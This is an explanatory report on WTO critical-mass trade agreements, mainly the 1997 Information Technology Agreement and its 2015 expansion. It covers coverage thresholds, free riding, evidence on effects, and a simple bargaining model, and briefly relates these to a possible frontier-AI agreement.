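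The standard timetable cut duties in four equal steps, on 1 July 1997 and on 1 January of 1998, 1999 and 2000. A 6.9 per cent duty, for instance, fell to 5.2, then 3.5, then 1.7, then zero. Participants could agree on different steps, and the European Union cut its 7 per cent duties on semiconductors faster, by half in July 1997 and by a quarter of the original rate in January 1998 and again in January 1999. Participants generally had to remove other charges on imports of these products by July 1997.

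Each participant that was already a WTO member then sent its schedule changes to the whole membership. Other members had three months to object, after which the director-general certified the new schedule. From then on, even governments that had refused to join, such as Brazil's, could enforce the zero duties, because WTO judges enforce members' schedules, though not the agreement itself. Taiwan was not yet a member and had no schedule, so it promised to make the cuts on its own until it joined.

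Many participants needed approval at home before they could change their schedules. The director-general certified 13 of the changed schedules in the second half of 1997 and another ten during 1998, well after the first duty cuts were due. The 92.5 per cent share therefore belonged to governments that had notified their acceptance, some of which had not yet completed their domestic procedures. The Annex required the share to be tested only once, and it has no clause suspending the cuts if a large participant fails to follow through or if the share later drops below 90 per cent.

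The share of trade covered did not drop in this case. By 2020 the agreement had 82 participants, which accounted for about 97 per cent of trade in the products it covers, according to the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement* page. But a group that feared later defections would want a coverage test it could repeat.

### Telecommunications and finance

Adlung and Mamdouh count two services deals of 1997 as critical-mass agreements. These deals also had high coverage, but their legal texts contain no percentage. Governments assembled a critical mass before they closed each deal and did not make it a condition for entry into force. Under a strict definition, only the Information Technology Agreement had a coverage threshold.

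| Deal, with date of agreement | Governments | Coverage | Condition for taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications, 15 February 1997 | 69 | Over 91% of world revenue in 1995 | Acceptance by all participants, or a decision by those that had accepted |
| Information technology, 26 March 1997 | 40 | 92.5% of world trade in the listed products | Participants with approximately 90%, and agreement on staging |
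| Financial services, 12 December 1997 | 70 | Over 95% of trade in the sector | Acceptance by all participants, or a decision by those that had accepted |

By April 1996, when the telecommunications talks were due to end, 48 governments had offered to open their markets, according to ITCILO's *The WTO Negotiations on Basic Telecommunications*. The United States found the offers too weak and walked out, according to Raghavan's *Telecom Liberalisation Accord* (1997). The European Union, the United States and Slovakia submitted improved offers that November, and others followed over the winter. When the talks closed in February 1997, 69 governments had made commitments. The Quad and Australia alone had 77 per cent of world telecommunications revenue, and many smaller markets, including South Korea, Brazil and Mexico, made up the rest of the total.

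All the participants were supposed to accept the result by 30 November 1997. If some did not, those that had could decide whether to start anyway. The start was planned for 1 January 1998 but slipped to 5 February. By then 72 governments with nearly 93 per cent of telecom revenue had agreed to open their markets, according to *Liberalisation of World Telecom*.

The financial services deal followed a similar course. The United States had stayed out of an interim agreement in 1995 because it considered other members' offers inadequate. On the final night of the new talks, 12 December 1997, it asked for more time, and the chairman stopped the clock at midnight. The WTO (1997) reported that negotiators adopted offers from 70 countries a few hours later. With earlier commitments included, 102 members had obligations in the sector. The protocol was to take effect once all participants had accepted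 it, with the same fallback for those that had accepted by the end of January 1999.

The coverage figures for services also mean less than the one for information technology. Every participant in the Information Technology Agreement had to cut tariffs to zero on the same list of products, with only the timing open to negotiation. In services, each government decided how far to open its market and recorded this in its schedule. A country that promised little still added its whole telecommunications market to the 91 per cent. This helps explain why the United States could reject an agreement in 1996 without any dispute about a percentage. It was judging what the others had offered, which a coverage share does not measure.

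Governments in the services talks could also limit free riding by filing an exemption from MFN treatment for a particular measure, an option the tariff deal lacked. Nine did so in telecommunications, among them the United States, India and Brazil. In the financial services deal, the United States kept a limited exemption for insurance, in case other countries forced foreign companies to sell their holdings.

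## What the Information Technology Agreement changed after 1997

According to Anderson and Mohs, world trade (exports plus imports) in products covered by the agreement grew from $1.2 trillion in 1996 to $4.0 trillion in 2008. This was 10.7 per cent a year, compared with 7.1 per cent for all manufactured goods. Quantities probably grew even faster than value, because prices were falling. The average price of American IT imports fell by 6 per cent a year between 1996 and 2005, while other manufactured imports became slightly more expensive.

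Most of this growth would probably have happened without the agreement. Households and offices were going online and buying mobile phones. Trade grew fastest between 1996 and 2000, while governments were phasing out the duties, but that was also the internet boom. When the boom ended, trade shrank for two years even though most of the duties had gone. Manufacturers were also spreading their production over more countries. If a company makes a chip in one country, tests it in a second and puts it into a phone in a third, the chip adds to recorded trade each time it crosses a border.

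Before the agreement, rich countries charged an average duty of only 2.7 per cent on the products it covered. Removing a duty that small can't explain why trade more than tripled.

### What the agreement added

*Evaluating the impact of the WTO information technology agreement* (Bora and Liu, 2010) was an early attempt to isolate the agreement's effect. Bora and Liu applied a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them, to data for 1988 to 2003. According to Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn (2018) in *Peeling Away the Layers*, they found that participants imported on average 14 per cent more of the products it covered after joining than countries outside the WTO did. Because the comparison is with countries outside the WTO, the figure may include some of the general effect of WTO membership. The data also end in the year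 China joined the agreement.

Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn had a better comparison, because the agreement covers only about half of all IT products. Using data for 1996 to 2012, they compared trade in the covered products with trade in the other half, and also with trade in machinery more broadly. A boom or recession that affects both groups equally does not distort the comparison. They also looked separately at "passive" joiners, countries that joined because some other deal required it. These countries had no say in the product list, and an imminent surge in their electronics exports was not their reason for joining.

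| Change | Estimated effect on trade in the covered products |
|---|---|
| Duty falls by one percentage point | Imports rise by 0.7% |
| Duty reaches zero | Imports rise by a further 6–13% |
| Passive joiner commits to zero duties in the WTO | Imports rise by a further 7–14%, exports by 17–23% |
| Other participant makes the same commitment | No clear overall effect on imports or exports |

Going from 1 per cent to zero does more for trade than cutting a high duty by several points. The two economists think this is because customs officials inspect duty-free goods less often, since an importer has no duty to evade by understating a shipment's value or misstating its origin. The commitment itself matters because a company that plans to assemble computers in a country needs to know that the duty on imported parts won't come back after it has built the factory. The passive joiners did import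 more parts and export more finished products, and this result holds when China is excluded.

The average duty among the founders and others that chose to join was 2.5 per cent. On these estimates, cutting that duty to zero would increase a country's imports of the products by at most about 15 per cent, while total trade in them rose by about 240 per cent. The agreement therefore had a real effect, but a small one compared with everything else happening in the industry. The estimate could be somewhat low, because cheaper chips probably also increased trade in the uncovered products used for comparison.

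Passive joiners that were already in the WTO had a right to duty-free access to the participants' markets before they joined the agreement, so their extra exports must have come largely from abolishing their own duties on parts and promising not to restore them. A country that stayed out to free ride was therefore giving up something valuable, although several of the passive joiners' governments had been sceptical and joined only under pressure.

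*Tariff Cuts, Policy Uncertainty, and the Force of Many* (Chochua and Iodice, 2026) examined whether countries gain more by cutting duties together than one at a time. It studied the updated product list of 2015, which 50 participants agreed to. Ten products on the list had no customs code of their own, so each government decided how to classify them. The United States classified polishing pads for semiconductor wafers as machine parts, the European Union and China classified them as textile articles, and Canada removed the duty under both headings. The number of countries that cut duties under a given customs code therefore varied for reasons that had little to do with trade policy.

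They found that the new list improved exporters' access to the participants' markets by 4 to 6 per cent, and that nearly half of this came from the countries acting at the same time. The benefit of acting together became positive once the countries cutting their duties accounted for about 66 per cent of world imports, well below the usual threshold of 80 or 90 per cent. The 66 per cent figure is the point at which joint cuts begin to produce extra trade. It doesn't measure how many free riders governments will accept before they refuse to sign, and it depends largely on how customs offices classified ten products.

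### India's complaint

India had some of the highest duties before the agreement, so its electronics makers lost a lot of protection. Its government has since been among the most critical participants. Indian officials have argued that the early tariff cuts nearly wiped out these makers, while China took most of the gains.

The WTO replied in its 2012 history that access to affordable IT equipment was instrumental in making India a leader in software and consulting services. Software firms can prosper while computer factories close, so this claim, though plausible, doesn't answer the complaint. A better reply is that India had not built much of an export industry behind its high duties. In 1997 its trade in the covered products was about a twentieth of Malaysia's. The WTO also lists Costa Rica and several South-East Asian countries among those that developed electronics manufacturing after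 cutting their duties, so free trade in computers doesn't always destroy local producers.

None of this shows how Indian manufacturers would have fared if India had kept its old tariffs. Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn found no significant export gain for countries that joined by choice, a group in which they included India, but that finding is an average over dozens of countries, most of them rich. The experience still seems to have affected later choices, since India was the largest participant to stay out of the 2015 update.

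### Why free riders joined

Between 1998 and 2012, another 31 governments joined. By Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn's classification, 27 of them did so mainly to get something else:

- Thirteen were joining the WTO, among them China, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and Vietnam. An applicant has to satisfy the existing members, who could insist on the agreement as part of the price.
- Nine, mostly in Latin America, wanted a free trade agreement with the United States. Panama joined in 1998, nine years before it signed one.
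- Five were preparing to enter the European Union and had to adopt its trade policy.

Only Mauritius, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait joined mainly for the agreement's own sake. Every country then negotiating to enter the WTO could have joined in 1997, but only Estonia and Taiwan did. So the coverage threshold brought in the governments needed to start the agreement, and most of the later growth came from the bargaining power participants had in other negotiations.

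Some governments see their own reasons to make duty-free commitments even when they already benefit from other countries' cuts. In April 2026 Vietnam began negotiations to join the updated list, seeking lower costs and better access to technology, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam launches talks to join expanded Information Technology Agreement* (2026).

Mexico got most of the agreement's benefits without joining. In 2008 it was the eighth-largest exporter of the products it covered, and it sent 87 per cent of those exports to the United States and Canada, its partners in a regional trade agreement. Its factories also got cheap inputs because it had abolished its own duties on many electronic parts and machines, though unlike a participant it could bring those duties back.

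### China and the moving share

China accounted for 3 per cent of trade in the covered products in 1996. President Jiang Zemin announced in 1997 that China would join the agreement, although Chinese industry was sceptical. The announcement was a gesture to the United States and other trading partners while China was negotiating its entry into the WTO. China committed to joining the agreement when it entered the WTO in 2001, and joined in 2003.

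When China joined the agreement, its trade in the products covered was worth $250 billion a year, more than Japan's had been when Japan signed in 1996. China became the largest exporter in 2004 and the largest trader overall in 2005. By 2008 it had nearly 19 per cent of the total. Anderson and Mohs attribute part of this rise to the agreement, which made imported parts cheaper for Chinese factories. They also credit much of it to WTO membership, which assured foreign investors that goods made in China would get MFN treatment abroad. China was already the third-largest exporter in the year it joined the agreement, so the agreement can't have caused the earlier part of the rise.

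Countries outside the agreement had about 6 per cent of the trade in 2008. If China had stayed out and its trade had grown as it did, the participants' share would have been about 75 per cent. The agreement would still have stayed in force, because the participants had to meet the 90 per cent test only once. China, the world's largest exporter, would have been a free rider.

China was not pivotal in 1997, but a group trying to start the same agreement in 2008 could not have reached 90 per cent without it. The founders were lucky, or well advised, to begin while China's share of the trade was still small and to have the WTO negotiations as a way of bringing it in later. A coverage threshold for frontier AI would face the same problem if a newcomer could catch up within a few years, because meeting the threshold at the start would be little guide to later coverage.

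The Information Technology Agreement's measured coverage depends on whether one counts exports or imports. VOV's *Vietnam starts negotiations to join expanded Information Technology Agreement* reports 83 participants in April 2026, one more than in 2020, and 97 per cent of world trade in IT products, a figure from the WTO's annual report for 2025. The WTO's 2012 history also gives 97 per cent as the participants' share of trade, but its statistical chapter puts them at 96 per cent of exports and only 90 per cent of imports in 2010. Several medium-sized markets that imported these products were still outside the agreement, so the result of a strict test based on imports alone would have been close.

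### A product list that nobody could update

The agreement covers only the products on its list. A device invented after 1996 is duty-free only if it fits an existing customs code or description, so the list was bound to become outdated. The negotiators foresaw this and provided for periodic reviews, but changing the list required a consensus of the participants.

The first review began within months and was due to finish in June 1998. Fourteen participants submitted lists of products to add, and earlier disputes resurfaced. The European Union and Japan wanted to include certain photocopiers, which the United States considered extremely sensitive. Malaysia, Singapore and Hong Kong wanted to include consumer electronics, which the European Union and India opposed. Malaysia threatened to block printed circuit boards unless it got its way. After the European Union and the United States agreed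 on how to proceed with photocopiers, India objected to radar and navigation equipment.

In November 1998 the chairman of the participants' committee proposed a smaller package. By December, 35 of the 44 participants could accept it. India and Malaysia could not, El Salvador and the Philippines wanted more time, and the others gave no reason. When the committee returned to the subject in February 1999, no delegation asked to speak. Participants did not agree on an updated list until 2015, and only some of them accepted it.

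India had about 0.3 per cent of the trade in the covered products at the time. The entry rule had allowed governments with 92.5 per cent of the trade to go ahead without the rest, but the amendment rule gave every participant a veto, whatever its size. A coverage threshold for amendments might have avoided this problem. It would not necessarily have saved the 1998 package, since Malaysia was a large trader and the silent objectors are unknown.

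Participants also failed to agree on what the existing list meant. The agreement listed 55 products by description, and governments matched them to different customs codes. Customs experts met in 1999 and 2000 and eventually found a single suitable code for 18 of them. The chairman circulated a draft decision on those 18 in October 2011, but a revision of the international customs codes had by then affected 16 of the codes involved, and participants adopted no decision. They were still working on the problem in 2025, when they welcomed initial steps on 22 products, according to the WTO's *Members seek to broaden ITA participation, examine links with AI and e-commerce*.

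### The case against the European Union

Participants settled some arguments about new devices by talking. In 2005 Japan complained that Indonesia and Thailand were charging duty on digital cameras that could also record video, and both eventually stopped. The European Union was less accommodating about three other products:

- flat-panel displays that could connect to a computer but also to other equipment;
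- set-top boxes that could access the internet and also record programmes;
- multifunction printers that could also scan, copy and fax.

Some newer devices combined a product on the agreement's 1996 list with one that negotiators had left off it. The European Union told its member states to classify many of these devices under headings that carried a duty. The United States, Japan and Taiwan regarded them as updated versions of products that the European Union had promised to admit duty-free, and took the case to a WTO dispute panel in 2008.

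The panel decided largely in their favour in August 2010, and the WTO adopted its report the following month. The panel compared the devices with the wording of the European Union's schedule and found that a set-top box with a recorder could still fall under the agreed description of a set-top box with a communication function. The printers did not belong under the photocopier heading the European Union had used, because they do not copy by photocopying. The panel also found that the European Union had applied new guidance on set-top boxes before officially publishing it.

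The ruling kept the old commitments from shrinking as devices took on new functions, but it could not add a product that none of the codes or descriptions covered. In September 2008, the month the WTO set up the panel, the European Union had proposed a general review of the agreement, including its product list. Because of the dispute, the committee did not discuss the proposal for two years.

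## Why a coverage threshold limits free riding: the economics, 2001–2015

The European Union insisted on a threshold of about 90 per cent in 1996 to protect itself in one negotiation. About ten years later, trade experts began to recommend critical mass as a general method because the WTO's main negotiations had stalled.

WTO members launched those negotiations, the Doha Round, in November 2001 and planned to finish by the end of 2004. The WTO and its predecessor had already completed eight rounds and brought average industrial tariffs below 4 per cent. A ministerial conference in Cancún collapsed in 2003 over whether to add new subjects, and ministers failed again in July 2008 over a special safeguard for farm imports. Bagwell, Bown and Staiger (2016) called the round "seemingly moribund".

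Critics blamed the "single undertaking", which can mean either that members settle nothing until they have settled everything or that every member has to accept every part of the result. With more than 150 members, either rule lets a dispute over farm imports hold up a deal on something else.

### Proposals for getting around the deadlock

In 2007 the Warwick Commission, a panel at the University of Warwick, recommended in *The Management of Global Trade* that groups of members be allowed to make agreements that the rest need not accept. It had first considered weighted voting, in which a decision would need support from members with a set share of world trade or income and from a minimum number of countries. It rejected this partly because governments would struggle to agree on the thresholds, and partly because each vote would formally overrule some of them.

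It preferred critical mass, on seven conditions:

- New rules are needed to protect or refine members' existing rights and obligations, or cooperation in a new area would clearly benefit the world as a whole.
- The obligations are binding, and members can enforce them through dispute settlement.
- Signatories extend the benefits to all members, while only signatories take on obligations.
- Members consider which countries might lose from rules in new areas, and how to help them.
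- No other international forum is evidently more suitable.
- The membership gives technical help to developing countries that want to take part.
- Outsiders can join later, as of right, on terms no more demanding than those the first signatories accepted.

The Commission named no percentage. It expected the criteria for a critical mass to emerge as members discussed each proposal. This leaves the problem it had found with voting, because a group still has to agree on how much is enough. The Commission also used the term broadly. Its precedents included the Information Technology Agreement and several Tokyo Round codes, even though the codes required no particular share of trade.

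Stoler and Gallagher (2009), in *Viability of alternative frameworks for agricultural trade negotiations*, applied the idea to farming, the subject that had done most to delay the Doha Round. They calculated that 53 of the WTO's 153 members accounted for more than 90 per cent of world trade in wheat, soybeans, maize and barley, so an agreement could reach that coverage without the other 100. They wanted an agreement that allowed no exceptions in advance, had enforceable obligations and preferably gave its benefits to everyone. At a minimum, it should not harm outsiders' existing rights.

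They tested the proposal with researchers in Brazil, China, India and Indonesia, and at a conference in Adelaide in December 2008. Most participants thought it came too late to save the Doha Round but was worth trying afterwards. Gallagher and Stoler (2010) complained in *Viability of a Critical Mass Framework for Agricultural Trade Negotiations* that by the end of 2009 the draft terms for agriculture ran to 123 pages and members had still not agreed on them.

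*WTO 'à la carte' or WTO 'menu du jour'* (Hoekman and Mavroidis, 2015) made a case for closed plurilateral agreements, whose commitments apply only to signatories. WTO rules make such an agreement much harder to conclude than a preferential trade deal outside the organisation. *Embracing Diversity* (2015), by the same pair, called this difference inefficient for the world as a whole and urged members to make new plurilateral agreements on regulation easier. Hoekman and Mavroidis thought the WTO could manage the possible harm to the wider trading system. Their argument supports agreements among smaller groups, but it doesn't support a coverage threshold, because a closed agreement doesn't need one.

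A later column, *Clubs and the WTO post-Nairobi*, discusses groups that extend their benefits to all WTO members. The WTO's services agreement lets a member add regulatory promises to its schedule, but the agreement on goods has no such provision. People often infer that a group wanting to bind itself on product regulation, for example, would need every member's consent. A coverage threshold is therefore easiest to use for tariffs, where each participant can change its own schedule.

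### A model with four states

Suppose that states A, B, C and D have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of world trade in some group of products. Each gains in proportion to the share of trade that the others open. A government that opens its own market loses political support among the companies and workers it had protected.

The cost ratio is this political cost divided by what the state would gain if markets with 100 per cent of the trade opened to it. At a cost ratio of 0.40, a government will open its own market if it gets access to more than 40 per cent of world trade in return. For each dollar of its own trade, its net gain in points is:

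*net gain = percentage of trade opened by the others − 100 × cost ratio (if it opens its own market)*

If all four states open their markets, all four gain. A gains 60 points from access to the other 60 per cent and loses 40 by opening its own market, a net gain of 20, while D's net gain is 50. But under MFN treatment, A would get the same access with its own market closed, and would keep all 60 points. Each state is 40 points better off staying out, whatever the others do, so no state opens its market and none gains anything.

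Now suppose that the agreement takes effect only when participants have 90 per cent of the trade. A, B and C are then pivotal, because if any of them stays out, the rest have at most 80 per cent. A therefore has to choose between the agreement and no agreement. The table gives each state's net gain if A, B and C take part and D does not.

| State | Share of trade | Share opened by the others | Net gain at cost ratio 0.40 | Net gain at cost ratio 0.55 |
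|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 10 | −5 |
| B | 30% | 60% | 20 | 5 |
| C | 20% | 70% | 30 | 15 |
| D (outside) | 10% | 90% | 90 | 90 |

At a cost ratio of 0.40, A, B and C all join. D would net only 50 points by joining, so it rides free and does best of all, but free riding is limited to a tenth of the trade.

Suppose a recession then makes protection more popular and the cost ratio rises to 0.55. A would have to give up 55 points for access to 50 per cent of the trade. It refuses, and the deal fails even though B and C would both have gained. The largest state drops out first because so much of the world's trade is its own, and opening its market gives it no new access abroad.

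B and C could save the deal by compensating A. If gains and costs grow with each state's trade, A's loss is 5 × 40, or 200 units, while B gains 150 and C gains 300. But A can demand compensation even when the cost ratio is 0.40 and it would gain anyway. The others can't observe its true political costs, and they can't start without it. A coverage threshold therefore reduces free riding by giving the largest states more bargaining power. (Talks on environmental goods, which also sought a critical mass, collapsed in 2016.)

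This power was less useful in the Information Technology Agreement than in the model. Malaysia, for example, joined even though the Quad had refused its requests for extra products. The model also leaves out the benefit of cheaper imported parts, which Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn's passive joiners received. A government that valued this benefit enough would open its market whatever the others did.

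A more serious weakness is that all four states in the model both buy and sell. This fits trade in computers, because a country that exports laptops usually imports chips, but farm trade often goes in one direction. China sold food mainly to Japan, South Korea and the European Union but bought it mostly from the United States, Brazil, Australia and South-East Asia. In a deal on a single crop, an exporter may have nothing to offer its customers in return. Stoler and Gallagher report that Chinese trade officials doubted the approach for this reason, although many Chinese trade experts thought it could work.

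Their research partners in India also found mainly an interest in keeping protection, which corresponds to a high cost ratio in the model. Most of the outside commentators doubted that deals on single commodities would open markets much. Stoler and Gallagher accepted that agreements on a type of policy, such as ending trade-distorting subsidies, had better prospects. Countries with nothing to exchange in wheat might be able to exchange concessions across farming as a whole.

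### Why 90 per cent?

The usual threshold of 80 or 90 per cent is a convention and does not follow from the model. At a cost ratio of 0.40, any threshold above 80 and up to 90 per cent would have the same effect. A threshold of 70 per cent would fail because C could stay out without stopping the agreement, and A would then have to open its market in return for access only to B's 30 per cent.

A threshold of 100 per cent would save the deal at a cost ratio of 0.55. D would have to join, A would get access to 60 per cent of the trade for its 55 points, and all four would gain. But requiring every state to join would give even the smallest a veto.

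A threshold must also be believable, which it is only if the states that have signed would rather have no agreement than a smaller one. At a cost ratio of 0.40, A, B and C would gain from an agreement without D, so D could refuse to sign and wait for them to drop the requirement. At 0.55, they could not drop it without A losing from the agreement. The right level therefore depends on the sizes of the states and on political costs that governments have good reason to exaggerate.

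The escape clause in the Information Technology Agreement protected participants from a single holdout, but it also reduced the pressure on that holdout to join. An agreement to limit frontier AI would need its own calculation of the coverage threshold, because its members would be restraining an activity instead of opening markets.

### Evidence from tariffs

Economists have disagreed about how much free riding MFN treatment causes. Governments can limit free riding by defining products narrowly. A German-Swiss treaty of 1904 cut duties on certain brown or dappled cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level and grazed for a month each year above 800 metres, so few other countries could benefit. Negotiators may also balance their concessions so that outsiders gain little, or break off the talks when someone tries to free ride.

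Ludema and Mayda (2009), in *Do countries free ride on MFN?*, looked for the effects of free riding in American tariffs. There are no public records of which countries bargained over which product, so they built a model to predict this from trade data. In the model, one country imports a product from several others. Exporters can offer the importer concessions in return for a lower tariff, or stay out of the talks and get the lower tariff anyway. The participants always choose the tariff that is best for them jointly. They cannot commit to a worse one to punish free riders, because they would renegotiate it. This assumption rules out a binding coverage threshold, so the model describes ordinary WTO bargaining.

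If the importing government feels no pressure from its own producers and has no free trade agreements, and exporting governments care only about national welfare, the result is:

*tariff rate = (1 − participants' share of exports to the importer) ÷ elasticity of export supply*

The elasticity measures how much foreign suppliers cut their sales when the price they receive falls. When it is low, they absorb much of the tariff by accepting a lower price, so the importing country has more reason to charge one. If the elasticity is 5 and no exporter takes part, the tariff is 20 per cent. It falls to 4 per cent when exporters with 80 per cent of the trade take part, to 2 per cent at 90, and to zero when all do. Each extra point of coverage lowers the tariff by the same amount, so there is no special reason in this formula to set the threshold at 90 per cent either.

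Large exporters have much more reason to take part than small ones. An exporter with 40 per cent of the market gains four times as much from a given tariff cut as one with 10 per cent, and its participation also makes the cut about four times as large. It will therefore give up roughly sixteen times as much for a deal. So only the largest exporters bargain in the model, which matches a long-standing WTO convention that countries negotiate each tariff with their principal suppliers.

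Ludema and Mayda measure how concentrated exporters are with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the exporters' squared market shares. A single exporter gives an index of 1. Four exporters with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.30. In a numerical version of their model, all exporters take part only when the index is above about 0.42.

They compared the index for 75 manufacturing industries in 1993, at the end of the Uruguay Round negotiations, with average American tariffs in 1995–1999. Industries with an index 0.10 higher tended to have tariffs about 0.8 percentage points lower, a fifth of the 4.2 per cent average. They estimated that American tariffs would have been a third lower without free riding.

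Concentration might reflect something else about American politics or industry, so Ludema and Mayda controlled for imports relative to domestic production. In another test, they used the concentration of exporters to Canada to predict concentration in the American market, and the estimate was similar but much less precise. With 386 narrower industries and the same controls, the effect was only about half as large, so its direction is more certain than its size.

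A second study, Ludema and Mayda's *Do terms-of-trade effects matter for trade agreements?* (2013), covered more than 30 WTO members. Its main prediction was that concentration should matter most where the importing country can push down foreign suppliers' prices, and the data supported this. Ludema and Mayda estimated that WTO negotiations had made average tariffs 22 to 27 per cent lower than if each country had set them alone. In a 2011 draft, they had estimated the reduction at about 20 per cent and calculated that countries had achieved 63 to 80 per cent of the cuts that negotiation could have produced if nobody had been able to free ride.

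The draft compares footwear with instruments, such as optical and measuring equipment. Importing countries have about the same power over foreign prices in both industries, but the index averages 0.4 for footwear and 0.7 for instruments. Negotiations achieved a much smaller share of the possible tariff cut in footwear, where many small exporters each had little reason to bargain.

Ludema and Mayda (2010) acknowledged, however, that Bagwell and Staiger had found no sign of free riding in the tariffs of countries that had recently joined the WTO. That may be because existing members can make tariff cuts a condition of entry, so an exporting country has less need to offer concessions in return for each cut.

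Free riding may also have become less of a problem since the Uruguay Round. Mayda, Ludema and McClure (2015), in *Dragons, Giants, Elephants and Mice*, found that exporters subject to MFN tariffs had become more concentrated on average between 1993 and 2012. The main cause was the spread of preferential trade agreements, whose members are not counted because they no longer pay the MFN tariff. By their reasoning, a completed Doha Round would have lowered tariffs further, and a lack of large exporters was not what prevented its completion.

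These studies are good evidence that free riding kept some tariffs higher than they needed to be. They are weaker evidence for coverage thresholds, because the negotiations they examined had none. The footwear result suggests that a threshold would be most useful where there are many exporters, but that is also where a group would find it hardest to assemble 90 per cent of the trade.

### Why outsiders may support a threshold

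Environmental treaties have a similar problem, since a country that does nothing still benefits when others cut pollution. The economist Scott Barrett argued in the 1990s that a voluntary treaty tends to attract few members when full cooperation would achieve the most. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), an experimental study, reported that almost all environmental treaties require a minimum number of ratifications, but that little was known about how well these minimums promote cooperation.

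Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) asked in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* why countries that want to free ride would accept a minimum participation rule. They modelled the treaty as a three-stage game in which countries choose the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and finally set their policies. In the model, some countries sign and others don't, and the treaty has just enough members to take effect. If one member left, the treaty would fail and that country would lose all its benefits, so each member has a reason to stay.

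The model explains why a country may vote for a minimum even though it does not intend to sign, as Carraro and colleagues pointed out in a 2003 version. In the four-state example, D gets nothing without a threshold and 90 points with a 90 per cent one, so it has good reason to support the rule. D would be less keen on a 100 per cent threshold, which would make it join and leave it with 50 points. A, B and C would each get 10 points more at 100 per cent than at 90. All four can therefore agree that a threshold is necessary but disagree about its level.

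A minimum number of countries works like a coverage threshold only when the countries are of similar size. If the agreement needed any three of the four states, B, C and D could bring it into force without A, which has 40 per cent of the trade. B would then gain access to only 30 per cent of the trade in return for opening its market, so at a cost ratio of 0.40 B would refuse.

### What small exporters lose

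In a negotiation that needs everyone's consent, a small country can withhold its consent until the others deal with something it cares about, such as cotton subsidies. Under a coverage threshold its consent is unnecessary, so the large traders choose the subject and the product list, and the small country gets whatever access follows. Some respondents in developing countries told Stoler and Gallagher's partners they feared that established exporters would also use critical-mass deals to keep new competitors out.

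MFN treatment partly addresses this fear, because a newcomer can use the lower tariffs without signing. It does not help a country whose main export is left off the list, as consumer electronics were in 1996. The Warwick Commission conceded that smaller deals leave fewer opportunities to trade one interest for another. It proposed keeping part of the single undertaking. Members could negotiate several critical-mass agreements at the same time and conclude none until all were ready. That would give more countries something to bargain with, but would also bring back some of the delay the Commission was trying to avoid.

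Small exporters had limited influence under the old method too. The principal suppliers that Ludema and Mayda describe did most of the bargaining over individual tariffs, even in rounds that formally included everyone. Their 2011 draft puts food, textiles and clothing, which many poor countries depend on exporting, among the products where negotiations had lowered tariffs least. Those countries could veto the final package because it required consensus, but the veto did not get them low tariffs on what they sold.

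## A second round: expanded IT coverage agreed, environmental goods abandoned, 2012–2016

Between 2012 and 2016, groups of WTO members tried twice more to reach an agreement with a coverage threshold of about 90 per cent. One group agreed to abolish duties on another 201 information technology products. The other negotiated over environmental goods, such as solar panels and wind turbines, until talks broke down in December 2016. The United States, the European Union, China and Japan took part in both negotiations, and China made large demands late in each.

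### Bargaining with China over IT products

The participants in the original agreement failed to update its product list in 1998 and did not take up the subject again for more than a decade. In May 2012 Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and the United States proposed new talks. According to Chochua and Iodice, negotiators had a preliminary list of roughly 357 items within months, but disputes over liquid-crystal displays and machine tools stopped the talks in July 2013.

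The talks resumed but stopped again on 21 November 2013, with about 250 products under discussion. China had named about 140 products as sensitive. It wanted to exclude 57 of them and phase out its duties on the rest slowly, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trade groups call on Premier Li to bring China back*.

By now China traded so much that the group could not reach about 90 per cent without it, so much of the bargaining took place between China and the United States. Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama gave their negotiators guidance at a meeting in California in June 2013 and announced an understanding in Beijing in November 2014, according to USTR's *Joint Statement by Trade Ministers of China and U.S* (2015). China reportedly dropped a demand for phase-outs of up to ten years as part of the understanding, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

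After 17 unsuccessful rounds of talks on the product list, the WTO's director-general, Roberto Azevêdo, stepped in and concentrated on products that most participants already supported. On 24 July 2015 the participants agreed on a list of 201, including newer types of chip, touch screens, satellite navigation equipment, video game consoles and medical scanners. The WTO's *The Expansion of Trade in Information Technology Products (ITA Expansion)* (2015) put annual trade in these products at $1.3 trillion, about a tenth of world trade in goods. Duties on video cameras were as high as 35 per cent in some markets.

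Under the new declaration, no party had to cut its duties until the parties had approved, by consensus, draft schedules representing approximately 90 per cent of world trade in the products. The text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2016), left the calculation to the WTO Secretariat, as in 1996, but omitted the 1996 escape clause for a small shortfall. China could therefore block the agreement by withholding its schedule, and any other party could block it by refusing to approve China's.

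Most of the remaining argument was about timing. Under the standard timetable, duties would fall in four equal steps between July 2016 and July 2019. Japan, Norway and Singapore offered to abolish all their duties at the start. Thailand had asked for seven years on 104 tariff lines (the individual entries in a customs tariff) but reduced its request to 16 lines. The head of the American semiconductor industry's trade association complained in the South China Morning Post article *China 'has not budged an inch'* that China still wanted five or seven years for 81 lines shortly before the WTO's ministerial conference in Nairobi.

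China and the United States settled their timetables in Nairobi on 16 December 2015, and the whole group concluded the deal that day. Its 24 participants represented 53 WTO members, counting the European Union and its member states separately, and accounted for about 90 per cent of trade in the covered products. The WTO estimated that 88 per cent of the participants' imports of these products would be duty-free from July 2016 and 95.4 per cent by 2019.

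China kept some of its delays. Under the WTO's *Schedule CLII- People's Republic of China*, China would start cutting its duties on computed tomography scanners in July 2018 and on magnetic resonance scanners in July 2019, when countries on the standard timetable would be finishing their cuts. China did not send its commitments to the WTO for inclusion in its binding schedule until October 2016. Six of the 24 participants had still not done so at the start of November, according to Inside Trade's *ITA expansion deal now six countries shy of full implementation* (2016). As in 1997, the group had reached its threshold before all the promises were legally binding.

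### A clause to suspend the deal

Late in the negotiations, China also proposed an amendment that would suspend the deal if its membership fell below a critical mass. *A Welcome Expansion of the Information Technology Agreement Has Arrived*, a commentary from the American technology think tank ITIF, mentions the proposal as one of several Chinese moves that held up the talks.

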